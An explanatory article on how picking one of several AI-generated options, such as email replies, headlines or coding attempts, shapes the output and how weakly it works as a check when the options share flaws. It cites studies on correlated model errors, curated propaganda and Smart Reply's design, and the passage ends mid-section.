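# Choosing among AI-generated options: how a user's pick shapes the output and how well it works as a check

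## What it means to choose among AI-generated options

Many AI tools answer a single request with several finished outputs and have a person pick one. Email programs suggest a few replies, image generators show a grid of pictures, and coding tools run several attempts at the same change. The pick determines which output is used. Whether it also counts as a human check on the AI depends on what the person could see, refuse and change when picking.

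### A clerk and three replies

A customer service clerk at a furniture shop opens a complaint from an angry customer whose sofa arrived with a torn cover. Under the message are three replies from a language model, a program that generates text. One is an apology with an offer to replace the sofa, one is an offer of a full refund, and one is a request for photographs of the damage. Each reply is a *candidate*, a complete output that the clerk can accept or reject. The three together are the *candidate set*.

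When the clerk clicks on the refund letter, she makes a *selection*, which means picking one candidate from a set of two or more. If the program had shown her only that letter, with buttons to accept or discard it, her click would have been an *approval*, a yes or no to a single draft. If she then softens the greeting or cuts a sentence from the letter she picked, she is *post-editing*. If none of the three drafts will do, she needs a *rejection option*, a way to refuse them all, such as a "none of these" button, a new request, or an empty window where she can write the letter herself.

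Now suppose the refund letter contains a promise to pay for the customer's day off work, which the shop never does. That is a *flaw*, a property that should keep an output out of use, such as a false statement, a security hole or a harmful omission. She can avoid this one by picking a different letter. Suppose also that all three letters give the customer 14 days to send the sofa back, when the shop's rule is 30. That is a *shared flaw*, which appears in every candidate in the set, so no pick can avoid it.

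The clerk can still change or stop what the system produces at several *control points*, which include picking a letter, editing it and pressing "send". She may go through all of them without stopping, since each is subject to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking it needs. Picking the best letter is a *relative judgement*, a comparison of the candidates with one another, whereas deciding whether a letter is good enough to send at all is an *absolute judgement*. If she makes only the relative judgement, she can pick the best letter and still send a customer the wrong deadline.

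### Why one request yields different answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw affects all the text after it, so a letter that begins with "Unfortunately" will continue differently from one that begins with "We are so sorry", even when the request was the same.

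Temperature controls how random the model's output is. The newsletter article *Temperature, Top-P, and Why Neither Knob Is the One You Want* describes it as flattening or sharpening the probabilities. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, these become 67% and 33% at a temperature of 2, so the unlikely token turns up more often. At 0.5 they become 94% and 6%, and the generated options start to look alike. A related setting, top-p, first discards the unlikely tokens, keeping only the smallest group whose combined probability passes a threshold such as 90%.

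Developers cannot always change these settings. Anthropic returns an error if a developer requests a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. Anyone who wants more varied options there needs another method, such as writing several prompts (one for an acceptance, one for a refusal, one for a reply that asks a question) or using several models. Dartmouth's *How can I compare the results of two different models?* describes a university chat service that lets a user send one prompt to several models, or several copies of the same model, at once.

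The image generator Midjourney has a "chaos" setting that runs from 0 to 100. According to Midjourney's *Chaos / Variety*, higher values make the images in a set differ more, but the images may also follow the prompt less closely.

None of this adds a fact that was missing from the request. If nobody gave the model the 30-day rule, the tenth letter will omit it as the first did, unless the model happens to guess it. The newsletter's rule of thumb is that when outputs seem wrong, the cause is almost always missing context or ambiguous instructions in the prompt, and no temperature setting fixes that.

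### Forms in use in 2026

The reply button is the form closest to the clerk's case. Gmail has offered short ready-made responses since 2017. In 2024 Google added longer ones based on the whole email thread (*Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies*, 2024). The user hovers over a response to preview it, then edits it or sends it immediately. Google (2025) extended them to business customers. Google's *How to use Gemini in Gmail to manage your inbox like a pro* shows three full replies with different intentions, each under a short header. For a friend's question about pickleball lessons, the headers might be "confirm sign up", "decline sign up" and "request more information".

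According to Google's help page for Suggested Replies, paying users get personalised replies that match the tone of their past emails and use details from them, such as flight times. A "Sources" button lists the emails behind a suggestion, so a careful user can check the suggestion against them. Google warns on the same page that suggestions may be inaccurate.

Many email apps offer only one AI-generated reply at a time. In *Content-Driven Local Response*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) found that the mobile versions of Gmail, Outlook and Superhuman share a pattern in which the user types an instruction in a pop-up, reads one generated reply and accepts it with a button. The user is therefore approving a reply rather than choosing among options. The pop-up also covers the incoming email, so users have to judge the reply from their memory of that email.

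Image generators show their candidates side by side. According to Midjourney's *Getting Started Guide*, each prompt produces four images, which a user can take in at a glance.

Chat assistants tend to show alternative responses one at a time. In the Gemini app, users can press a button to generate a new version of the latest response and use arrows to return to earlier ones, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*. Occasionally a chat tool shows two answers side by side for the user to pick the better one, as in the preference votes of Google AI Studio, a site where developers try out Google's models.

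Coding agents, programs that carry out a whole programming task by themselves, give users the largest options to choose among, because each option is a full attempt at the task. OpenAI's *Command line options* lists a setting for one to four attempts at a task in its coding tool Codex. In the code editor Cursor, a command called "best-of-n" gives the same task to several models, each in its own separate copy of the project. Cursor's *Worktrees* recommends the command for picking the strongest result "before applying anything", and the command merges nothing into the user's main copy. A developer therefore makes two decisions, first which result to pick and later whether to apply it. A Gmail user who immediately sends a suggested reply makes both decisions at once.

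Ranked lists are common in medicine and planning. A diagnostic aid may list possible illnesses from most to least likely, and a planning tool may rank routes or courses of action. The person still chooses, but from a list that the software has already ordered.

### Selection and its neighbours

The standard classification of how people and AI write together comes from Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*. They searched 692 papers, kept the 70 in which people and AI produced text together, and sorted them into five kinds of interaction based on what the person controls, whether the model revises its output in response, and who starts.

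In *guiding*, the person first gives preferences such as keywords, length or style, and the model then generates the final text. In *selecting or rating*, the model first produces candidates, and the person controls only which one becomes the final product. In *post-editing*, the person rewrites the model's draft and the model does nothing further. In the remaining two, the person and the model go back and forth. In *interactive editing*, the model updates the rest of the text after each human change, and in *writing with model assistance*, the person writes while the model offers suggestions.

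Real tools combine selection with other kinds of user control. For example, the headline-writing experiment in *Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2023) began with selection alone, then added guidance, and then post-editing.

Cheng and colleagues' category "selecting or rating" is too broad for the question of oversight because it includes both multiple choice and yes-or-no ratings. A clerk who picks the best of three letters makes a relative judgement, while a clerk who passes or fails a single letter makes an absolute one. A tool that is good at drawing out relative judgements may never prompt an absolute one. The survey has no category for automatic ranking by another model because it covered only what humans do.

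The differences show up if the wrong 14-day deadline is in everything the model generates:

| Interaction | What the clerk does | Can it keep the wrong deadline out of the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | States her wishes before the model generates anything | Yes, if she thinks of the deadline beforehand |
| Selection | Picks one of three letters | No |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects one letter | Yes, by rejecting it, but then she has no letter |
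| Post-editing | Changes the text | Yes, if she notices the error |
| Automatic ranking | Nothing; a model puts the letters in order | No |

Selection and automatic ranking are becoming harder to tell apart in programming tools. Cursor announced "best-of-n" with a supervising agent that comments on the competing results so that the user can pick, or merges parts of several into one. Some users had built this for themselves. In a forum post, *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a subscriber described requesting four versions of a program, pasting all four into another model and asking which best matched the original request. The subscriber is still selecting if they read the four versions and treat the answer as advice, but if they simply take the recommended one, the model has made the selection and the human has approved it, perhaps without reading any code.

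### Two hard cases

A clerk who gets one letter at a time and presses "regenerate" until she is satisfied may see six letters in all. If she judges each one as it comes, without going back to compare, she is approving or rejecting individual letters, and regenerating is how she rejects one. She is selecting among them once she uses the arrows to return to an earlier version because it was better than the later ones.

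The distinction matters because persistence feels like diligence. A short calculation shows what it is worth. Suppose a share *f* of drafts contain a flaw, the clerk notices a flaw with probability *d*, and she sends the first draft in which she notices nothing wrong. If the drafts are independent of one another, the letter she sends is flawed with probability

*f*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *fd*).

If 20% of drafts contain a flaw and a clerk has an even chance of noticing it, about 11% of the drafts she accepts will be flawed. The formula does not include the number of regenerations; only noticing the flaw lowers the risk. A clerk who overlooks every flaw and regenerates only to get a friendlier tone stays at 20%, as long as friendliness and accuracy are unrelated. When every draft shares the flaw, *f* is 1 and the formula also gives 1. A clerk who does nothing but regenerate will then eventually miss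 the wrong deadline and send it, unless she catches it every time.

Hidden drafts are the other awkward case. When Google launched Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini, Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* promised a few different drafts "so you can pick the best starting point". 9to5Google's *Google's next Bard update brings 'more variety' to drafts* (2023) described a screen with one main reply and a "view other drafts" button that opened three responses. A candidate set consists of what the person is shown, so Bard users were selecting only if they clicked the button. Someone who copied the main reply without clicking had approved a single draft, however many others the system had generated. A company that counted every such reply as a human choice among several would overstate what its users did. The more consequential choice, which draft to put on top, was made before the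 user saw anything.

### Preferring and stopping

A user's pick can express a preference, and it can also stop a bad output from going any further. People easily confuse the two because the same click may do both.

Some picks only show which option the user prefers, not whether it is good enough to accept. In Google AI Studio, according to Google's *Feedback*, users who see two responses side by side choose the one they prefer, and Google records the vote and both responses to improve its models. The preferred response doesn't have to be good. In a forum post, *Stupid Feature*, a ChatGPT user complained about the same arrangement. Once, the two answers were practically identical apart from a capital letter. At other times both were entirely wrong, and the user felt forced to pick one anyway. Such a vote can correctly identify the better of two wrong answers, but it doesn't protect the user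 from choosing a wrong one.

Cheng and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom liked choosing among three summaries because it took so little work. Many also complained of a lack of control. One worried that if none of the three was good enough, the task became "just a matter of picking the least bad one". Another admitted to being less mentally invested than when writing. The researchers had written the summaries by hand as mock-ups, and the interviews recorded impressions, so the study doesn't measure how many errors a reader would miss when choosing. But it does suggest that people find selection easy partly because they pay less attention, and checking the output requires attention.

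Designers nevertheless tend to expect selection both to shape the output and to check it. Ding (2024), in *Advancing GUI for Generative AI*, reports a study of 120 AI-generated analogies meant to help people rethink a problem. Participants found most of them useful but rated up to a quarter as potentially harmful, chiefly because of unsettling content. As a remedy, Ding proposes human intervention and lists selection, rating and post-editing together. In the furniture shop, post-editing lets the clerk correct the deadline, while selection only lets her choose the letter she likes best. Her choice stops a bad letter only if she notices what is wrong with it and has something better to send. The definitions can't tell us how often a pick based on preference also works as a check, because that depends on how people behave.

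## What picking one of several can and cannot change

Even a careful user can only swap one generated option for another. How much that helps depends on how much the options differ and on what the user responds to when comparing them.

### The gain from a larger set

Suppose the furniture shop scores out of 100 each letter that a model writes for one complaint, and the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. About two thirds of the letters score within one standard deviation of the average, or between 50 and 70.

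With two letters, the gain takes only a few steps to work out. Two random draws from a bell curve lie 1.13 standard deviations apart on average. The midpoint between them is, on average, the ordinary mean, so the better letter lies half the gap above it, at 0.56. For a set of any size N, the average position of the best candidate is

*m*(N) = ∫ *x* · N · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(N−1) d*x*,

where φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x* and Φ(*x*) is the share of letters below *x*. The expression inside the integral weights each quality level *x* by how likely it is that one of the N letters lands there while all the others fall below it.

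| Candidates in the set | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain for a perfect judge, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| Gain for a judge whose ratings correlate 0.5 with true quality | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

A perfect judge who picks from four letters therefore sends one worth about 70 points instead of 60. Four more letters add only 4 points, and doubling the original 10-point gain takes about 32 letters in total.

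The bottom row is closer to real life. Let *r* be the correlation between the clerk's ratings and true quality, where 1 means she ranks letters perfectly and 0 means her ratings have nothing to do with quality. Her gain is *r* times *m*(N), because a letter she rates one standard deviation above average is, on average, only *r* standard deviations better than average. Something other than quality also pushed her rating up. At *r* = 0.5, she gets less out of four letters than a perfect judge gets out of two. At *r* = 0, her pick is no better on average than a random one. If *r* is negative, because she likes something that makes letters worse, each extra candidate makes her pick worse on average.

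These gains are also measured in standard deviations of the letters that a single request produces, so they are smaller when the letters are alike. If the four letters are near copies, with a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 10, even a perfect pick gains only 2 points. More generally, suppose that letters to many customers vary in quality and that a share ρ of this variance is common to all the letters in a set, perhaps because the request was vague. The clerk's choice can only make use of the remaining variance, so her gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which halves it when ρ = 0.75.

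### What a pick does to a flaw

Flaws need their own calculation. Let each of four letters contain a flaw with probability 10%, independently of the others.

A clerk who spots every flaw but has to pick one of the four letters sends a flawed one only when all four are flawed. That happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or in one request in 10,000.

A clerk who can't see the flaw, and whose taste is unrelated to it, sends a flawed letter 10% of the time, the same rate as if she sent a single letter unread.

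The person picking can also favor the flawed option. The refund letter that promised to pay for the customer's day off was probably the warmest of the three, and a clerk who wants to calm an angry customer likes warmth. If a flaw doubles a letter's chance of being picked relative to a clean one, each clean letter has a weight of 1 and each flawed letter a weight of 2. When *k* of the four letters have the flaw, the flawed letters have a total weight of 2*k* and the clean ones 4 − *k*, so the clerk picks a flawed letter with probability 2*k*/(4 + *k*).

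| Flawed letters in the set | How often such a set comes up | Chance that she picks a flawed letter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 29.16% | 2/5 | 11.66% |
| 2 | 4.86% | 4/6 | 3.24% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 6/7 | 0.31% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.01% |

The products add up to about 15.2%, so giving this clerk a choice has raised the shop's rate of bad letters by about half. The rate rises with the number of letters offered, from 13.0% with two to 16.6% with eight, and approaches 18.2% as the set grows. If the flaw instead halves a letter's chance of being picked, the rate with four letters is 6.0%, which is an improvement but still far above 0.01%.

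All of this assumes that the letters go wrong independently. If they share a flaw, as they did with the wrong 14-day deadline, every letter in one set in ten has it. The clerk who spots every error, the clerk who spots none and the clerk who prefers warm promises then all send a flawed letter 10% of the time. If clerks can reject the whole set, the one who spots every error sends no flawed letters. Experiments have tested how readily people reject sets with no correct option.

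Real sets will lie somewhere in between. If the overall rate stays at 10% but half of the flawed letters come from sets in which all four share the flaw, someone who spots every flaw but has to pick one letter will send a flawed one 5% of the time. That is about 500 times as often as when the flaws were independent. When people rely on picking as a check, the similarity of the candidates therefore matters far more than their number.

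### How alike the candidates are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement of how similar models' answers are. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored each pair of answers for similarity, with 1 as the maximum. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

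Answers to the same request can reach a similarity of 0.8 without being near-repetitions, because they share a topic, a length and a tone. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to Jiang and colleagues' comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, though they call these only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but the score alone can't establish that two answers contain the same idea.

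It is also unclear whether people would do any better, because neither team has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

Counting ideas avoids the trouble with similarity scores, and it supports much of the original worry. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A sculptor, the second most common comparison, appeared in 18.4% of the 750 answers, while a river appeared in 80.5%. At that rate, a user who asks one of these models for four drafts will get a river in all four at least 42% of the time, averaged over the models (0.805 to the fourth power).

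Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this is close to the worst case. Changing the prompt also helped somewhat. Across the twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. This fell to 34–35% under the strongest rewordings, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. The number of distinct ideas hardly changed. A company that builds a writing tool can therefore get a more varied set with little effort by rewording the request without the user seeing it, though they didn't test whether the extra variety lowers quality.

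### How often the candidates are wrong together

If every option uses a river as its metaphor, the writing is dull, but it misleads nobody. Questions with a known answer give better evidence about shared flaws, because researchers can count how often several attempts fail in the same way. These studies describe the sets of options a person would have to pick from, but none of them had a person pick.

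Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly and drew 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 repeated it. Across Qwen and Llama models of nine different sizes, the larger ones made far fewer errors that changed from one attempt to the next, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. So as models grow, a larger share of their remaining mistakes are ones a user can't escape by pressing "regenerate".

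Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, seems to have the same effect. In earlier comparisons, models with and without reasoning also differed in size and training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Each model answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems eight times in each mode. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match.

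| Problems and model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mathematics problems, smaller model | 38% | 51% |
| 500 mathematics problems, larger model | 30% | 49% |
| Hard science questions with four options, smaller model | 65% | 77% |
| Hard science questions with four options, larger model | 61% | 74% |

The chance rose in all ten comparisons that Althoubi made. Reasoning also made the models wrong much less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so a user who picks among a reasoning model's answers will see fewer sets that are mostly wrong.

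However, the bad sets that remain are harder to recognise. When drafts disagree, the difference warns the user. A clerk who reads "14 days" in one letter and "30 days" in another will look up the rule, whichever letter she prefers. If every letter gives 14 days, nothing on the screen prompts her to check.

She may not get around this by asking several companies' models, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more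 often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, which weakens the case for combining the best models available.

Forecasts fit the same pattern. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Tan and colleagues report a more hopeful result. A large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which one Qwen model made a self-consistent error. This doesn't contradict the 60%. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and their multiple-choice format left few possible wrong answers. Tan and colleagues used free-text questions and counted every one on which the Qwen model made such an error, including those the Llama model answered correctly.

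A person picking among models would most like to know how often at least one of them is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about the Colombian legal system, and at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. This was so even though the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model scored 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%.

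A lawyer who could recognise the right answer on sight (a high *r* in the arithmetic above) would thus do better with the fifteen answers than with any one model. A layperson who trusts the most common answer (a low *r*) would do worse than someone who used only the best model. Mixing models can put a good candidate in the set, but somebody still has to recognise it, and agreement among the models is a poor guide to which answer is right.

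### Picked headlines

In the next experiments, people actually picked among AI-generated options. The models are several generations old, so the results are best read as history, and as evidence of what picking does rather than of what current models can do.

Ding and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience in journalism, editing or writing and gave each of them 20 news articles that needed headlines. Ten wrote the headlines by hand. Ten picked from three that GPT-3.5 had generated in July 2022. Another ten could also steer the model with keywords, and the last ten could both steer it and edit the result. Then 20 evaluators ranked six headlines per article from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). The six were one from each of the four groups, the published headline, and one that the model had produced without human involvement.

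| How the headline came about | Mean rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Published with the article | 3.2 |
| Model alone | 3.2 |
| Keywords, then picking | 3.4 |
| Keywords, picking, then editing | 3.4 |
| Picking from three | 3.7 |
| Written by hand | 3.8 |

Picking a headline took about 32 seconds, compared with 112 for writing one by hand. But the picked headlines ranked clearly below those the model had produced alone. Although picking from three should in theory have improved the headlines by up to 0.85 standard deviations, it apparently made them worse.

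The results don't establish that people make headlines worse by picking among them. The model-alone condition had only 20 headlines, one per article, which the evaluators ranked repeatedly. A few that happened to be good could have raised the average, and the significance test treated each ranking as a separate piece of evidence. The three options also weren't independent draws, since the model wrote them as a list in reply to a single request. If it tends to put its strongest headline first, people who sometimes pick the third will, on average, end up with worse headlines than if they had always taken the first.

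Small differences in wording could also change the rankings. For an article about unvaccinated soldiers, one evaluator put the model's "Army National Guard Faces Recruiting Crisis Amid Covid Vaccine Deadline" first. A nearly identical headline that a participant had picked came third because it left out the word "Covid", which the evaluator wanted for search engines.

Still, the experiment shows no sign of the gain a good judge would have achieved. The writers and evaluators used the same written criteria (taste, attractiveness, clarity and truth), but the writers' picks did not match the evaluators' preferences. Ding and colleagues measured overall quality and didn't count false statements, so their data can't show whether the writers who picked caught any errors.

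### Picked poems

The pick had a clear effect in Köbis and Mossink's *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (2020). They gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, the opening lines of poems by Maya Angelou, Hermann Hesse and other professional poets and had it write continuations. For one group of readers, they agreed on the best of GPT-2's attempts, and for another they took an attempt at random from the same batch. Each reader saw ten pairs, each with one poem by the poet and one by the model, and could win €0.50 for telling them apart.

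Readers identified the human poet in 6.55 out of ten pairs when the model's poems were chosen at random, well above the five expected from guessing. When a person picked the model's poems, readers managed 5.37, which did not differ significantly from guessing. Both groups used the same model and the same batch of poems, so the difference came from the pick alone.

That result rests on two people's picks for a handful of poems, and 5.37 is close enough to the threshold that the data only weakly favour the view that readers were guessing. Readers also still preferred the human poems. Köbis and Mossink asked a separate group of 384 readers which poem they liked more, and these readers chose the human poem 6.69 times out of ten over random GPT-2 poems and 6.23 times out of ten over picked ones. Picking therefore narrowed the gap in appeal a little, and it removed most of what had let readers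 identify the GPT-2 poems.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, ran a related test with nine newer models, although software did both the picking and the detecting. Each model wrote 20 replies to a social media post that a real person had also answered. One program picked the reply closest in meaning to the real person's, and another picked the reply that looked most likely to pass as human. Picking for human-likeness typically cut the accuracy of a separate AI-text detector by 5 to 10 percentage points, but never to the 50% expected from random guessing. With one Qwen model the drop was often minimal, apparently because its 20 replies were too similar.

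The two programs picked the same reply only 5–10% of the time, and two random picks from 20 would match 5% of the time. On the social network Bluesky, the program that selected for meaning raised the typical similarity to the real reply to 0.51. The program that selected for human-likeness left it at 0.32, about the same as with no selection. This is the case of *r* = 0 in practice, since picking from 20 candidates brought a sizeable improvement in the quality selected for and essentially none in the other.

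### Picked propaganda

A person might select for text that persuades readers as well as for text that passes as human. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, started with six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran. They had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 American adults how much they agreed with the main claim of each article, either after reading a version of it or without reading anything on the topic.

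| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without the two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Better-written prompt, best of three articles | 52.7% |

The table includes two human activities that are often both called "curation". The rise from 43.5% to 45.6% came from absolute judgements, in which a person read each article and discarded it if it failed to make the intended claim. The rise from 46.4% to 52.7% came from a relative judgement, in which a person picked the best of three for each topic.

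For that second judgement, though, Goldstein and colleagues relied on the survey results, not a person's pick, to identify the best article after readers had responded. A propagandist who had to guess in advance which of three articles would work best would gain less, so 52.7% is better read as an upper bound. Chance also inflates the figure. If about 400 people read each article, sampling error alone would raise the highest result among three equally persuasive articles by about 2 percentage points.

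A later study of a real campaign, *Generative propaganda*, compares articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after a propaganda site called DC Weekly adopted AI tools. According to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, 880 American adults found the articles from both periods about equally persuasive and the site equally credible. That suggests AI helped the campaign publish more without losing readers' trust. But the comparison covers everything that changed at the site when it adopted the tools, so it can't isolate the effect of human picking.

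One of the six claims in the GPT-3 experiment was that Saudi Arabia had committed money to the wall on the US–Mexico border, and Goldstein and colleagues note that several of the six were false or debatable. Keeping only the articles that made the intended claim, and then the most convincing of those, raised agreement without making any claim truer. A propagandist does this on purpose, but a clerk who picks the warmest letter can do it by accident, and if a company trains its model on her picks, the next set of letters may lean the same way. Selection amplifies whatever the person responds to, so it improves accuracy only if the person responds to accuracy.

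## How the set of options steers the result

Users usually don't choose which options they see. Those options come from a company's training data, filters and product rules, all of which can change what a user sends without anyone overruling the user.

### The last word

A common defence of suggestion tools is that the person has the last word, so the result is the person's. Wenker (2023), in *Who Wrote this?*, quotes a research review that credits users with "substantial agency" because they can use, ignore or modify a suggested message. In the furniture shop, the argument runs like this:

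1. No letter goes out until the clerk clicks on it.
2. She clicks on the letter she likes best of the three.
3. So the letter that goes out is the one she wanted to send.

The conclusion also requires that the letter the clerk wanted to send was among the three. Suppose she thinks the shop should send someone to repair the torn cover. None of the three letters offers that, so she picks the replacement. Both stated premises are true, but the shop still ships a new sofa that she thought unnecessary. If the model had written a repair letter instead of the request for photographs, then with the same opinions she would have sent it.

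A defender can fairly reply that she was free to write the repair letter herself, but that argument depends on how hard it is to refuse the options offered. She gets the letter she wants if it is in the set, or if writing it is less trouble than settling for one of the three. Wenker thinks refusing is harder than it looks because of time pressure, complacency and priming, in which seeing a suggestion influences what the user thinks of saying.

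*Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough idea of how much time it takes to reject a draft. In the study, 120 people played the staff of a legislator's office and answered three letters from constituents. Participants without AI help took 16.4 minutes on average for all three, while those who could generate a full draft took 8.5. Discarding a draft and starting over would therefore add about two and a half minutes per letter. Participants with drafts did so in only 2 of their 120 replies, and in 31 they sent the draft unchanged.

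A third group could call up menus of five candidate sentences as they wrote. They called up between six and seven menus per letter and took a sentence from about half of them. Refusing a sentence takes a few seconds, so people refused often. People may also have kept the full drafts because they were good, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how easy it is to refuse. Outside readers rated the replies based on full drafts as more helpful.

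### A proposer with an aim

The agenda-setter model from political economy describes what happens when one side writes the options and the other can only take them or leave them. In the version Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978, an official who wants a large budget puts a proposal to voters, who can accept it or fall back on a fixed amount. The worse the fallback, the larger the budget the official can get through.

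Suppose the firm behind the shop's writing tool earns a commission on warranties. A scale from 0 to 10 measures how hard a letter pushes the customer to buy one. The clerk wants a 0 and the firm wants a 10. She dislikes rejecting every option and writing her own letter as much as sending one that scores 4.

She will then accept any letter up to 4 and refuse anything higher. The firm wants the highest number it can get, so it offers her exactly 4 (assuming she accepts when the letter and refusing are equally bad). If the firm adds a button that opens the shop's standard letter, and her loss from refusing falls to 1, the firm can get her to accept at most 1. The result always equals her loss from refusing, until that loss reaches 10 and the firm gets everything it wants.

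More options don't help her if the firm writes them all. If it offers letters at 4, 7 and 10, she still picks the 4, but she may now feel that she chose well because she turned down two worse letters. The firm has no reason to add a letter at 2, because she would take it.

The number of options matters when nobody has picked them to work against the clerk who is choosing. If letters fell at random on a harshness scale from 0 to 10, the mildest of three would average 2.5, and the mildest of nine would average 1. Whether a longer list is worth having therefore depends on who wrote it. An easy way to refuse all the letters protects her whoever wrote the list.

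Ordinary writing tools have no such aim. Google, for example, does not profit when a user accepts a meeting. But the options these tools offer still suit some users better than others, because a model reproduces what was common in its training data and because companies add rules about what it may suggest. The US National Science Foundation's public repository summarises an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote with and without suggestions from a model that leaned towards Western norms. The suggestions sped up the Americans more, and the Indian participants shifted towards Western writing styles.

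### How Smart Reply fills three slots

Google's Smart Reply is the best-documented case of how a company assembles a set of options. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the original system, which offered three short replies in Inbox, a discontinued Google email app.

The system first estimated whether an email called for a short reply. It made suggestions for about 11% of messages and was meant to skip those with open-ended questions or sensitive topics.

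The system could suggest only replies from a fixed list. To build the list, the engineers collected the most frequent sentences from users' anonymised emails, and software grouped them by intent, such as thanking or declining. Human raters then checked the groups. The list was meant to keep out bad grammar ("your the best!"), overfamiliarity ("thanks hon!") and rudeness ("Leave me alone").

Next, a neural network scored each reply on the list by how likely it was as an answer to the email, with a penalty for replies that would fit almost any email. Finally, the system went down the ranking and skipped any reply with the same intent as one it had already chosen.

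For the email "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", all ten of the top replies were still versions of yes. Kannan and colleagues suspected that people say yes more often in emails and prefer to decline in less direct words. To give users "a real choice", they added a rule that replaced the third reply with the best-scoring no if the top two included a clear yes and none of the top three was a no. The user then saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". The system's successor, described in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), kept the rule.

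The rule is a good one, and users seem to have liked the variety, since the click rate fell by about 7.5% when the engineers switched off the variety rules. But the rule fixes only one gap, which the engineers had already noticed. Someone who wants to say they could come an hour later, or to ask why there is another meeting, still has no button for it. Clicks can't reveal such gaps, because users can't click on a reply that wasn't shown.

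Other rules removed certain suggestions. According to Wenker, early versions of Smart Reply suggested "I love you" more than anything else, because the model had no information about whether the user was writing to a spouse or a boss, and Google added filters on emotional statements. Google's developers also dropped all suggestions with gendered pronouns, after experimental models had used "him" for an investor and "her" for a nurse. Both changes spared users some embarrassment, but they also made the options deliberately different from what people would write.

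### Short, cheerful and awkward to refuse with

In *I Can't Reply with That*, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) studied what such rules and models produce in practice. They examined 2.8 million sets of three replies that Microsoft's Outlook offered to North American users in May and June 2019. They compared all the replies in the system's inventory, the replies it displayed and the replies users clicked.

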